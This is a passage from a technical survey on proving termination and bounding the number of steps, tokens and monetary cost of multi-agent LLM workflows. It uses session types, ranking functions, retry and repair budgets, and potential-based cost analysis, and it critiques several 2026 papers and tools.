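### Why deadlock-freedom gives neither termination nor bounded queues

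The theorem shows that a run can always finish, but it does not guarantee that it will. When the agents have not yet entered a loop, the proof completes the run by having the loop's owner choose to exit. In the pipeline, however, the verifying agent may reject every draft. ZipperGen's loops have no built-in counter, and its semantics allows complete executions with any finite number of rounds. Bollig and colleagues state that their correctness result applies to workflows that terminate, and that "every while loop is assumed to terminate".

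A developer can put a counter in the condition. Bollig and colleagues do this in a workflow where two language models discuss a medical diagnosis until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds, *R*. Each model makes one initial assessment and reconsiders once per round, so the workflow makes at most 2 + 2*R* language-model calls. It sends at most 5 + 4*R* messages, including control messages, so a limit of three rounds allows 8 calls and 17 messages. These bounds depend on the code that increments the counter, but the coordination proof treats that code as an arbitrary action, so someone has to verify it separately.

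Deadlock-freedom does not limit the queues either. Suppose the research agent sends sources to the analysis agent as it finds them:

```
while more@Research {
  act Research : (source, more) = search(topic)
  msg Research(source) -> Analysis(source)
} exit { epsilon }
```

In every round, the research agent sends a control message and a source without waiting for a reply. If the analysis agent has not started reading, the queue holds 2*n* messages after *n* rounds. The queue can grow without limit because the loop can always run once more. This can happen even in a loop without ordinary messages. Bollig and colleagues give an example in which one agent repeatedly tosses a coin and another performs a step of its own after each toss. The second agent can learn how many steps to take only from control messages, which can pile up.

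The developer fixes the problem by adding an acknowledgement, `msg Analysis(ack) -> Research(ack)`, at the end of the loop body, so the research agent has to wait for the reply before starting another round. The analysis agent replies only after it has read both the control message and the source. The queue to the analysis agent therefore never holds more than two messages, and the queue back never holds more than one, even though the loop can still run forever.

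The developer could also cap each queue and make the sender wait when it is full, but this can create new deadlocks. If two agents send each other two messages before reading any, and each queue has room for only one, both get stuck on the second send. This cannot happen with programs that ZipperGen derives, because the global workflow puts all their steps in one order. The earliest step that has not happened yet can always run, even if each queue holds only one message. The agents have already received every earlier message, so if the step is a send, its queue is empty, and if it is a receive, its message is at the front.

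All of this assumes that every agent runs the program derived for it, but an agent that represents another company may have reasons not to. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) extends choreographic programming, which also derives local programs from a global one, with statements about each agent's choices and preferences. Every protocol then corresponds to a game in the sense of game theory. In one example, a seller chooses a price and a buyer chooses whether to accept it, and a solver estimates how each would act given its beliefs about the other.

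Pact treats the choices as non-deterministic, just as a termination proof treats a language model's answers. The bookselling protocol has no loop, so it ends after a fixed number of steps if both sides follow it. The solver is used to work out whether they would want to follow it. Gopinathan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and have yet to formalise Pact's semantics. They give no termination or cost bounds.

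### Liveness, fair termination and message costs

Liveness is stronger than deadlock-freedom. It requires that every agent waiting to send or receive a message eventually does so, which rules out a workflow where two agents keep exchanging messages while a third waits forever. Proofs of liveness usually assume fair scheduling, meaning that the system cannot postpone an available communication forever. This assumption does not restrict what the messages contain, so the verifying agent may still reject every draft.

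Yoshida and van Glabbeek give the first machine-checked proof of liveness for multiparty session types, in about 14,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq. The proof covers synchronous communication, where the sender waits until the recipient takes the message, and applies only if the global type is balanced. A global type is balanced if, from any point in the protocol, every remaining participant must take part within some fixed number of exchanges, whichever branches the agents choose.

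The research pipeline is balanced because the research agent takes part at the start and the other two agents take part in every exchange afterwards. The pipeline is therefore live, although it can run forever. If the analysis agent also sends the accepted report to a user, the protocol is no longer balanced, because the user never receives anything if the verifying agent always rejects the report. The theorem then does not apply. Limiting the send-backs to three restores balance if the user also receives the unverified report after the last rejection.

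*Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (McDermott and Yoshida, 2026) proves safety, deadlock-freedom and liveness for programs whose messages wait in queues. Its types also let an agent send a message earlier than the protocol specifies, when this is safe. No algorithm can decide in every case whether it is safe, so a practical checker must reject some safe programs. Every recursive call must come after a send or a receive, so a program can't loop without communicating, but it can still exchange messages forever.

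Liveness proofs for real programs also depend on what agents do between messages. *Speak Now* guarantees that pending communications eventually become possible, but only if every event handler (the code that responds to a message) terminates. A handler, like a LangGraph node, may contain a complete agent loop.

Fair termination comes closer to a proof that the workflow stops. In 2022, Luca Ciccone, Francesco Dagnino and Luca Padovani developed a type system for it, which ensures that a conversation can always still end, and that it does end unless the agents avoid the exit forever despite infinitely many chances to take it. The pipeline with unlimited send-backs has this property. But as with workflow soundness, the fairness assumption is about the verifying agent's answers, so it may fail for an arbitrary language model. The type system also gives no maximum number of rounds.

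Resource-aware session types, which Ankush Das, Jan Hoffmann and Frank Pfenning introduced in 2018, put an upper bound on the total work done by communicating processes. The types attach a quantity called potential to processes and messages. Every operation that counts as work uses up some potential, and any potential a process passes to another is subtracted from its own. The total work therefore can't exceed the potential at the start.

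In the research pipeline, suppose each message uses one unit of potential. Let *p* be the potential that the loop needs at the start of a round. The draft and the verdict use two units, and after a rejection the loop needs *p* again, so *p* must be at least 2 + *p*. No finite number satisfies this, so the pipeline with unlimited send-backs has no type with a finite bound. With at most three send-backs, there are at most four rounds, so nine units are enough, eight for the loop and one for the message from the research agent.

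In *µACP*, Mallick and Chebolu (2026) also aim for provable efficiency, with a calculus for agents with limited resources. In large simulations, their protocol delivered messages with a median delay of 34 milliseconds, and 95% arrived within 104 milliseconds. These figures describe typical speed under the simulated workloads and do not limit how many messages a workflow sends.

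## Bounding the number of steps when loops, retries and repairs are allowed

The nine-step bound for the research pipeline depends on a single counter, but larger workflows have several. A program may retry a failed tool call, an agent may take many turns, and a later check may send finished work back to an earlier step. The total number of steps can then be far larger than any one limit, and if the program refills the wrong counter, the total has no bound.

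### One loop with one counter

This Python loop lets the analysis agent write at most four drafts:

```python
attempts = 0
while attempts < 4:
    attempts += 1
    draft = write(notes)
    if accept(draft):
        return draft
return None
```

The number of attempts left, 4 − `attempts`, is a ranking function for the loop. It is a whole number that falls by one on every pass, and the loop stops when this number reaches zero. The loop therefore makes at most four passes, whatever values `write` and `accept` return, provided both calls finish.

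A reviewer has to check that the counter changes on every path through the loop. Suppose the developer moves the increment to the end of the loop body and adds an exception handler that skips to the next pass when `accept` cannot parse the verdict. An unreadable verdict then leaves the counter unchanged, so the loop never ends if the language model always produces unreadable verdicts.

A ranking function can be something other than a counter, such as the length of a list of questions, if every pass of the loop removes one question and adds none. If answering a question can add follow-up questions, the length may not fall, but a total of weights assigned to the questions still can. Suppose each original question can add up to two follow-ups, each of those can add up to two more, and the third level adds none. If the three levels have weights of 7, 3 and 1, answering an original question removes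 7 and adds at most 6, and answering a first follow-up removes 3 and adds at most 2. The total weight falls by at least one with each answer, so each original question leads to at most seven answers, including its own.

### Nested limits multiply

Suppose the verifying agent may send a draft back three times, the analysis agent may take ten turns per round, and the program retries a failed tool call twice. If each turn requests at most one tool, the workflow makes at most 4 rounds × 10 turns × 3 tries = 120 tool-call tries. Multiplying the configured numbers 3, 10 and 2 gives only 60, because send-backs and retries don't include the first attempt.

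The limits multiply because the inner counters reset on each pass of the outer loop. If the program instead creates the turn counter once, before the first round, all four rounds share the ten turns, and the maximum falls to 10 × 3 = 30 tries. When loops run one after another, their limits are added.

No single counter in the nested version falls at every step, since the number of turns left resets to ten when a new round starts. The proof therefore tracks the list (rounds left, turns left, tries left) and uses lexicographic order, which compares lists of numbers from left to right. The termination proof for the pi-calculus used the same kind of order on its counts of sends. A new round lowers the first number, so the list falls even though the other two rise. The list can't fall forever, because the first number can fall only finitely often, the second can fall only finitely often while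 the first stays the same, and the third can fall only finitely often while the first two stay the same.

A falling list proves termination, but it bounds the number of steps only if something limits how far the later numbers can rise. For example, if a language model chooses the turn limit at the start of each round, the program has to cap that limit.

### Bounded recursion in λ_A

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, treats an agent's loop as a function that calls itself. The calculus λ_A extends the typed lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions, with language-model calls, tools, memory and a bounded loop. The loop has the form fixₙ *e* *v*, where *e* is the loop body, *v* is the current input and *n* is the number of rounds left. Two rules define it:

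- fix₀ *e* *v* returns *v*.
- For *n* > 0, fixₙ *e* *v* runs the body on *v* and gives it the function fixₙ₋₁ *e*, which the body can call to start another round.

Each use of the second rule is an unfolding. Liu's compiler turns an agent configuration with a limit of 20 steps into fix₂₀. In each round, its body calls the language model and, depending on the reply, either runs a tool and calls itself, or returns the current state and ends the loop.

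Liu's termination theorem states that fixₙ *e* *v* takes at most *n* unfoldings if every model and tool call returns. The proof is by induction on *n*. If *n* = 0, the loop never unfolds. Otherwise the body runs once and can start a loop with limit *n* − 1, which takes at most *n* − 1 more unfoldings.

A cost theorem builds on this result. If no single call costs more than *c*, the whole loop costs at most *n* × *c*. Liu calculates that an agent with 20 steps costs at most $0.20 at one cent per call.

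### A loop body that calls itself twice

The induction works only if the body calls itself at most once per unfolding. Liu's proof takes this for granted, but the type system of λ_A does not enforce it. The typing rule requires the body to take a function from some type τ to τ and produce another function from τ to τ. The following body, where *m* is a language-model call, satisfies the rule:

λ*self*. λ*x*. *self* (*self* (*m* *x*))

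The loop calls the model, starts one round with the reply, and then starts a second with the result of the first. Let *U*(*n*) be the number of unfoldings. Then *U*(0) = 0 and *U*(*n*) = 1 + 2*U*(*n* − 1), so *U*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. For *n* = 1, 2 and 3, this gives the weights 1, 3 and 7 from the follow-up questions. With *n* = 20 there are 1,048,575 unfoldings, each with one model call. At one cent per call, the loop costs about $10,486, compared with $0.20 for 20 calls.

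The loop still stops, because each nested call has a lower limit. Liu's count of unfoldings is also correct for an ordinary tool-using agent, whose body calls itself at most once whatever the model replies. The count is wrong for an agent that splits its task in two and starts a copy of itself on each half, because the number of copies can grow with each level even when nesting depth is limited. For example, if each agent can start four others and the limit is five levels, there can be 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 agents.

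The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that every path through the body uses *self* at most once. An affine type system, which lets a program use certain values no more than once, could enforce this. Alternatively, all the copies could share one counter, so that a limit of 20 allows 20 rounds in total.

Liu also checked the main results in the proof assistant Coq, in 1,519 lines with 42 theorems and no unproved gaps. The doubling body is a counterexample to the printed theorem under the printed definitions, so the Coq version must differ somewhere. It might restrict the body, count the depth of nesting instead of all unfoldings, or prove only that the loop ends. The paper does not reproduce the Coq statement, and Liu promises to release the code on publication, so the text alone does not show whether the Coq version has the missing condition. Liu's list of machine-checked results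 includes the termination theorem but not the cost theorem.

The cost theorem has a second problem. Its proof allows for one outside call per unfolding, but in the same sentence Liu describes the body as calling the model and then selecting a tool. If both calls cost money, the bound should be *n* × (*c*_model + *c*_tool). In tests of three agents, Liu uses this larger count, with up to 40 calls for the agent limited to 20 steps, and gives $0.40 as an example of a guaranteed maximum. The tests could not have exposed the discrepancy, because none of the five programs made more than *n* calls.

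### Checking 835 agent configurations

Liu used λ_A to build a checker for configuration files, collected 2,225 files from GitHub, and ran the checker on the 835 that contained valid agent configurations. It reported at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%). Liu calls these files "structurally incomplete" and does not claim that the agents fail, because frameworks often keep part of an agent's definition in Python code.

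The results for loops show how much this matters. At first, the checker flagged 483 configurations because they had no tool for ending the loop. Liu then taught it other ways in which frameworks stop an agent, and it sorted the 483 into three groups:

| How can the agent's loop end? | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The checker found no way for it to end | 88 |
| Only by reaching a step limit | 95 |
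| The framework's own code ends it | 300 |

To measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real, Liu checked a random sample of 50 reported errors against their repositories. The sample left out CrewAI, the framework behind more than half of the configurations. Of the 50, 27 were real (54%). In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing setting. When the checker also read the Python code, it dropped 22 of those false alarms, which raised precision to 96%. In a second sample of 175, which included CrewAI, it reported 89 errors and no false alarms.

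These figures have weaknesses. For the CrewAI files in the second sample, Liu relied on knowledge of the framework and did not inspect every file. Fourteen of the 50 errors in the first sample concern the step limit, but the results for all 835 configurations list only one error of that kind. A real error means only that a setting is missing from both the configuration and the code. Liu did not run the agents to see which would loop.

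### A fixed graph whose finished steps stay finished

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) removes loops between steps. In its proposed design, Graph Harness, a planner writes the workflow as a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to an earlier step. The graph cannot change while it runs. A step can repeat only as a retry after an error, and it never runs again once it has succeeded, failed for good, or been cancelled or skipped.

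Each step *v* has a retry budget *b*ᵥ and a timeout *τ*ᵥ, so it can run at most *b*ᵥ + 1 times. No step sits inside another step's loop, so these limits add up, and the whole graph has at most Σ(*b*ᵥ + 1) executions. Wei also gives a time limit of Σ*τ*ᵥ(*b*ᵥ + 1) plus the timeouts for human approvals. In Wei's example, a bug fix has ten steps, including two searches, two alternative patches and a test run. With two retries per step, there are at most 30 executions in total.

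Graph Harness is a design proposal without an implementation, and its proof is a sketch that contains a mistake. Wei bounds the number of state changes by the number of steps times the number of non-final states (six). This is wrong because a retry sends a step back through states it has already visited. A step that fails twice and then succeeds changes state eleven times. The bound on executions still holds, since it follows directly from the retry budgets.

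The design also sets no limit on how many times a step can request human approval. Wei's list of permitted state changes allows a step to receive approval, become ready, start running and ask again. To prevent this loop, an implementation would have to record that a person has already approved the step.

If retries fail, Graph Harness can change the step's settings, and if that fails too, it can request a new plan. The retry budget is one of those settings, so the original bound is guaranteed only if such changes cannot raise the budget. Wei requires the remedies to be tried in this order but sets no maximum number of new plans, so the bound covers only one plan. To bound the whole run, a developer would have to limit both the number of plans and the size of each. For example, a limit of three plans with at most 30 executions each would cap the run at 90 executions.

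### Repairing a finished step

In Graph Harness, a failed review can't send the analysis back for another try within the same plan. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow such retries and still prove a bound. Their workflows are also acyclic graphs. Each step has a worker, usually an agent, and a gate, a separate check that the worker cannot modify. Each attempt runs the worker once and then the gate once. Step *v* has at most *m*ᵥ attempts, and the developer can name an earlier step to restart if they all fail.

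In outline, the procedure works as follows:

1. Mark every step as pending.
2. Run each pending step once the steps before it have succeeded. Repeat its worker and gate until the gate accepts the work or the step runs out of attempts.
3. When no step can run, finish successfully if no step has failed or is still pending.
4. Otherwise, look for a failed step that names an earlier step to restart. If there is one and the run has had fewer than *R* repairs, record a new repair. Mark the earlier step and everything that depends on it as pending again, restore their attempts, and return to step 2.
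5. If no repair is possible, halt.

The limit *R* applies to the whole run, and nothing restores it. The bound is

total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) · Σ*m*ᵥ.

*Proof.* Let *ρ* be the number of repairs so far and *S* the number of attempts left across all steps. Order the pairs (*R* − *ρ*, *S*) lexicographically. Every attempt lowers *S* by one and leaves the first number unchanged. A repair may raise *S*, but it lowers *R* − *ρ*, so the pair still falls. Starting a step changes neither number, but each step starts at most once between repairs, so these starts cannot go on forever. The run therefore ends. It has at most *R* + 1 rounds, counting the first, and each round has at most Σ*m*ᵥ attempts. ∎

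We can also combine the pair into a single ranking function, (*M* + 1)(*R* − *ρ*) + *S*, where *M* = Σ*m*ᵥ. An attempt lowers its value by one. A repair lowers the first term by *M* + 1 and raises *S* by at most *M*, so the value falls by at least one.

Suppose four steps run in sequence with caps of 3, 5, 2 and 4 attempts, and the run allows two repairs. The caps add up to 14, so the run makes at most (2 + 1) × 14 = 42 attempts. The single ranking function starts at 15 × 2 + 14 = 44, which covers the 42 attempts and the two repairs.

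A run can reach 42 attempts if a failure of the last step restarts the run from the first step. This happens when, in each of the three rounds, the first three steps succeed on their last permitted attempt and the fourth fails all four of its attempts. If the failure restarts the run from the second step instead, each repair adds at most 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 attempts, and the maximum is 14 + 2 × 11 = 36. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser formula because an operator can calculate it from the declared limits without working out which steps a repair would restart.

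Without repairs, the bound is 14. Wei's formula gives the same number, since caps of 3, 5, 2 and 4 attempts correspond to retry budgets of 2, 4, 1 and 3. Allowing repairs multiplies the bound by *R* + 1, because a repair acts as an outer loop around the whole graph.

### Separate repair budgets

Each step already has its own attempts, but Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step also had its own repair budget, two steps could restart each other forever while both counters show repairs remaining. Their own rules forbid their example, in which two steps repair each other directly, because a repair can only restart an earlier step, and two steps in an acyclic graph cannot each come before the other.

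The problem can still arise if two steps share an earlier one. Suppose a fact check and a style check both follow the analysis step, and each can restart it once. Restarting the analysis also restarts both checks, because they depend on it. Suppose a restart also restores the repair budget of the check that did not ask for it. The run can then go on like this:

| Round | Fact check | Style check | Fact-check repairs left after the restart | Style-check repairs left after the restart |
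|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Passes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Passes | Fails | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Fails | Passes | 0 | 1 |

After round 3, the counters are back where they were after round 1, so the pattern can repeat forever without either check exceeding its limit of one repair. If a restart also restored the budget of the check that triggered it, one check could keep the run going by itself.

The run can continue forever only because its repair budgets are restored. If nothing restores them, the two checks can cause at most two repairs in total, so the run has at most three rounds. In general, if each step has a fixed repair budget *r*ᵥ, a run makes at most (1 + Σ*r*ᵥ) · Σ*m*ᵥ attempts. Separate budgets are therefore safe if they never refill, but a single counter for the whole run is easier to check. The engine built by Bhardwaj and colleagues rejects any graph that allows repairs without such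 a counter.

### Testing whether runs reach the bound

A valid bound can still be much higher than the number of steps any real run takes. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for this gap in a single loop, capped at ten attempts, in which a deterministic worker repaired records that lacked a checksum, one per attempt. They predicted one attempt per defective record, up to the cap. All nine runs, with between 1 and 16 defective records, matched the prediction. With 12 and 16 defective records, the loop stopped after ten attempts with some records still unrepaired.

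They also tested a second limit, which stops a loop after *w* attempts in a row without progress. If the last useful attempt is number *j*, the loop should end after at most min(*m*, *w* + *j*) attempts. With *m* = 10 and *w* = 3, they made the worker stall after 0, 1, 2 and 4 useful attempts, and the runs ended after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts, as predicted. This limit saves money on stalled runs, but it does not lower the bound an operator can state in advance, because *j* is unknown before the run and a worker that makes a little progress every time can use all *m* attempts.

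These tests show that the program counts attempts correctly in a single loop with a predictable worker. They involve no repairs, so they don't test the factor *R* + 1. In a separate experiment with real agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave four tasks to each of four agent programs, with up to four attempts per task. All 16 runs succeeded on the first attempt, and none came near the cap. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks were easy.

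### Attempts, model calls and success

A bound of 42 attempts may allow far more than 42 model calls, because the worker in each attempt can be a complete agent with its own loop. If each worker can take up to 20 turns with one model call per turn, the workers can make up to 42 × 20 = 840 calls. The termination theorem assumes that every worker and gate finishes, and it excludes runs that pause for human approval.

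The bound does not guarantee a result either. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw one loop use its entire budget and halt on every run, as proved, but the agent returned only empty output.

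## From a bound on steps to a bound on tokens and money

The repair example with 42 attempts allowed up to 840 model calls. Multiplying 840 by the price of one call gives a valid limit on cost only if no call costs more than that. In an agent loop, later calls usually cost more than the first, because providers charge for prompt (input) tokens as well as reply (output) tokens, and an agent's prompt normally contains everything that has happened in the run so far.

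### The growing prompt

Suppose the first prompt has *p* tokens, and each call adds at most *g* tokens to the history through its reply and the tool result that follows. The prompt of call number *k* then has at most *p* + *g*(*k* − 1) tokens, and the prompts of *N* calls together have at most

*Np* + *gN*(*N* − 1)/2.

For 20 calls with *p* = 2,000 and *g* = 1,500, this comes to 40,000 + 285,000 = 325,000 input tokens. Multiplying the first prompt by 20 gives only 40,000. The second term grows with the square of *N*, so 40 calls can use 1,250,000 tokens, almost four times as many as 20 calls.

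Liu's cost theorem for λ_A multiplies the number of rounds by the cost of the most expensive call, and it still holds when each round makes one call. The last and longest of the 20 prompts has 30,500 tokens, so the bound is 610,000 tokens, nearly twice the sum of all 20 prompts. The gap is wider for agents that finish early. In the tests in *$\lambda_A$*, no agent exceeded the bound, but it was two to three times too high for agents that stopped before their last permitted step.

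The formula holds only if the program enforces *g*. An output cap limits the reply, but the program must also truncate long tool results. If each of the 20 calls added 13,046 tokens, the length of the Kimi search result, the prompts would total about 2.5 million tokens.

Programs usually cut text by characters or bytes, so the developer also needs a safe conversion to tokens. Khan counts one token per byte for OpenAI's models, which was high enough in all 14 tests designed to break it. For Anthropic's models, the same kind of estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88, on nested tool descriptions, so Khan doubles it. These cautious estimates are typically four to six times the actual cost.

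Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the program caps each reply at 1,000 tokens and each tool result at 500, the 20 calls cost at most $0.975 for input and $0.30 for output, or about $1.28 in total. Leaving out the growing history would give an incorrect bound of $0.42.

The quadratic term disappears if the program doesn't resend the history. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that for a chain of *n* dependent steps, total input grows in proportion to *n*² when each call receives the full history, and in proportion to *n* when it receives only the results it needs. They tested this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the answer to the one before:

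| What the program sent | Input tokens per chain | Chains with the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| The full history at every step | 35,124 | 67 of 70 |
| Only the needed results, with a check of each answer | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |
| The whole chain in a single call | 1,311 | 65 of 70 |

Dropping the history did no visible harm here, although the check on each answer may explain the perfect score. These chains are also unusually well suited to dropping it, because the program can specify in advance which earlier result the next step needs, whereas a coding agent may need any file it read ten steps ago.

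### Context windows and caching

Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. Each prompt must fit in the window, so *N* calls with a window of *W* tokens use at most *NW* input tokens. For 20 calls and a window of 200,000 tokens, this limit is four million tokens, which is much weaker than the limit of 325,000.

The context window matters more in a loop without a counter. If the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per call, 132 calls fit into the window. A program that ends the run when the provider rejects the next request then uses about 13.2 million input tokens. A run with less growth per call lasts longer and costs more. At 100 tokens per call, 1,980 calls fit, and they use about 200 million input tokens. A developer who relies on the window to stop the loop therefore needs a lower bound on the growth per call, whereas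 the formula for a counted loop needs an upper bound.

Many programs avoid the rejection by trimming or summarising old messages. If the program never sends a prompt of more than 14,000 tokens, the 20 calls in the example use at most 226,000 tokens, because the first nine prompts grow from 2,000 to 14,000 and the other eleven stay there. From then on the total grows only linearly. But the context window no longer stops the loop, so the loop needs a counter. If a language model writes the summaries, the developer has to count those calls as well.

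When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, a provider can cache its work on that text and charge less for the repeated tokens. In the example, 294,500 of the 325,000 input tokens repeat earlier prompts, and 30,500 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 59,950 tokens at the normal price. The cost still grows with the square of the number of calls, but with a smaller constant factor.

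Zhao and colleagues calculated that, without caching, resending the full history used 11 times as many input tokens as sending only the needed results on their development set of mathematics chains. When they modelled a cache that recognises exact repetition at the start of a prompt, the ratio fell to 3.05. On an artificial chain of 64 steps, it fell from 7.1 to 1.72.

A guaranteed ceiling should still be calculated at the full price for every token, because the cache discount may not apply. A cached prompt can expire while the workflow waits for a slow tool or a person, and a program that edits an early message changes the start of every later prompt. If the provider charges extra to store text in the cache, the ceiling must include that charge too.

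### Output limits and hidden reasoning

An output cap limits the bill only if it covers every output token the provider charges for. Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and providers bill for this text even when they hide it from the user. Khan excludes these models from the main guarantee of the *Token Budgets* library on the grounds that `max_output_tokens` does not limit their hidden reasoning.

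OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation contradicts this. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the limit covers both visible output and reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that reasoning counts towards `max_tokens`, which "remains the hard ceiling on total output". In Anthropic's newer adaptive mode, the model decides how much to reason. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which documents the same models on Amazon's cloud service, also describes `max_tokens` as a hard limit on reasoning and answer together.

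Khan recommends that developers rely mainly on the providers' separate reasoning controls, such as Anthropic's `budget_tokens`. A proof can't rely on that budget, because Anthropic describes it as a target and not a strict cap. The effort setting doesn't provide a strict cap either, because at its highest level the model reasons with no constraint on depth, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

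Anthropic lets developers set `budget_tokens` higher than `max_tokens` when a model reasons between tool calls, which it calls interleaved thinking. This exception has caused confusion. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote on its *extended thinking* page that in this case "the token limit becomes your entire context window". According to the current page, the budget covers all the reasoning in one assistant turn, and `max_tokens` remains the ceiling.

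According to the documentation of *costwright*, a tool that computes budget limits for agent workflows, the `max_output_tokens` setting for Google's Gemini models does not cover reasoning, although Google bills reasoning as output. If so, a developer also has to set a thinking budget, and the ceiling on billed output holds only if Google enforces that budget.

A token cap also adds a possible outcome to the formal model of the workflow. A reasoning LLM can use all its allowed tokens before it writes any visible text, and the program then receives an empty answer at full price. If the program retries, those retries need a counter like any others.

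### The potential method

The formula for the growing prompt fits a single loop. For workflows with branches, retries and steps at different prices, the potential method behind resource-aware session types gives a general way to prove a cost limit. It stores enough credit in each state to pay for whatever steps can still follow. Grodin, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Functions as Types*, trace the method to work by Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan in 1985.

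Formally, a potential function Φ gives every state a number that is at least zero. Whenever a step of cost *c* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, the function must satisfy

Φ(*s*) ≥ *c* + Φ(*s*′).

The credit in *s* therefore covers the step and the credit that *s*′ requires. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the total cost is at most the starting state's potential minus the last state's. The last potential cannot be negative, so the run costs at most Φ(start). A ranking function that falls by at least one at every step is the special case in which each step costs one unit.

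The growing prompt makes a good test. Let a state consist of the number of calls left, *n*, and the length of the next prompt, *h*, and define

Φ(*n*, *h*) = *nh* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2.

A call uses *h* input tokens and leads to a state with *n* − 1 calls left and a prompt of at most *h* + *g* tokens. Substituting these values gives *h* + Φ(*n* − 1, *h* + *g*) = Φ(*n*, *h*), so the credit is exactly enough. With 20 calls left and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the potential is 325,000, as before. The function also gives a limit partway through a run. With five calls left and a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the rest of the run can use at most 115,000 input tokens.

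Potentials also let developers analyse a workflow in parts. *Bounded Expectations* (Ngo, Carbonneaux and Hoffmann, 2017) gives the rule for two programs run in sequence. If the initial potential covers the first program and leaves Φ′, and Φ′ covers the second, then the initial potential covers both. A developer can therefore replace the second program and check only that Φ′ covers the new one.

An agent may leave credit unused but may not copy it. If a supervising agent has 100 cents left and tells two sub-agents that each may spend 100 cents, together they can exceed the limit. The supervisor has to split the credit, for example into 60 and 40 cents. An affine type system can enforce this rule before the program runs. *Concordat* (2026), a library for typed conversations between agents, applies the same rule to its budgets while the program runs.

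### A price ceiling for the fuelled pipeline

For a Petri net, the potential can be a weighted count of tokens, as in the linear termination test. Each transition must lower the total weight by at least its price, instead of by at least one. If every transition does this and no weight is negative, no run costs more than the total weight of the start marking.

Take the research pipeline with fuel, in which each analysis uses one fuel token. Suppose research costs 2 cents, an analysis 4 cents, and a verdict 1 cent, whether the verifying agent accepts the draft or sends it back. These weights, in cents, are sufficient:

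| Place | `start` | `a` | `v` | `done` | `fuel` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

*Research* removes a weight of 2 and adds none, which covers its cost of 2 cents. *Analyse* removes 5 from `fuel` and adds 1 to `v`, which leaves 4 cents for the analysis. *Send-back* and *accept* each remove 1 from `v`, which covers the cost of the verdict.

With five units of fuel, the start marking weighs 2 + 5 × 5 = 27, so no run costs more than 27 cents. A run with one research step, five analyses and five verdicts costs exactly that much. Multiplying the eleven steps by the highest price per step would give a looser bound of 44 cents.

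The weights also cover the version with *give up*, which delivers the latest draft unverified when the fuel runs out. That step moves a token from `a` to `done`, which both have weight zero. If delivery is free, the ceiling therefore stays at 27 cents, although the run can now take twelve steps. A cost limit alone does not prove termination, because a free step can repeat forever. Termination needs its own proof unless every loop contains a step that costs something.

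The cost ceiling can also include repairs. Suppose a later check can send a finished report back for analysis and add five units of fuel, and the run has two repair tokens. Each token must have a weight of 25 cents to cover the fuel it adds, so the ceiling rises to 27 + 2 × 25 = 77 cents.

Because every condition is a linear inequality, a linear-programming solver can find the valid weights that give the lowest bound, as well as the combination of steps that produces the highest bill. Automatic amortized resource analysis, a family of type systems developed since 2003, uses the same approach for ordinary programs. Grodin and colleagues adapt its algorithm to produce a bound on resource use, together with a proof that their own, more expressive type theory can check. The main restriction is that the tool must choose the form of the potential in advance, usually a polynomial. A linear potential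 is enough for the pipeline, but the growing prompt needs a quadratic one.

The 4 cents in this example must cover the most expensive analysis. By the fifth attempt, the prompt may contain four rejected drafts and four lists of objections. A developer can either set a single price high enough to cover the fifth analysis or give each attempt its own price, which requires a place for each attempt.

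### costwright

costwright applies the potential method to existing agent code. A developer with the account name hernaninverso released it in June 2026 for workflows written with LangGraph, CrewAI or OpenAI's agent library. The tool reads Python source without running it and reports the largest number of steps that each workflow can take.

*A Potential-Based Calculus for Resource Bounds of LLM-Agent Workflows* describes the calculus behind the tool. The calculus builds workflows from seven constructs, which the tool's documentation doesn't list, and assigns them potential in the style of automatic amortized resource analysis. The main theorem is that if a workflow passes the type check, no execution spends more than its declared budget. According to the documentation, the proof assistant Lean 4 has checked this theorem, a termination measure, and the rule that a program cannot spend the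 same credit twice. The proofs contain no placeholders for missing steps and use only two of Lean's standard axioms.

The Lean proof covers workflows written in the calculus, but developers write theirs in Python. Before the theorem applies, costwright has to translate the Python into the calculus, and the code that does this is ordinary code that can contain mistakes. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025), which presents a related system for proving cost limits, acknowledges a similar gap. Its formal limits and measured costs belong to separate models, and it does not claim that the formal limits bound the measured costs.

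costwright sorts each workflow into one of five categories:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `certifiable` | The code sets an explicit limit |
| `default_dependent` | The only limit is the framework's default |
| `non_certifiable` | The workflow uses a feature outside the calculus |
| `runaway` | The run has no effective limit, for example because of a `while True` loop or `max_turns=None` |
| `parse_error` | The tool could not reconstruct the graph |

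If the research pipeline with unlimited send-backs relies on LangGraph's default recursion limit, it belongs in the second category. Setting `recursion_limit` in the code moves it to the first. Even then, the pipeline may stop with an error before it delivers a report, because the certificate covers only the budget.

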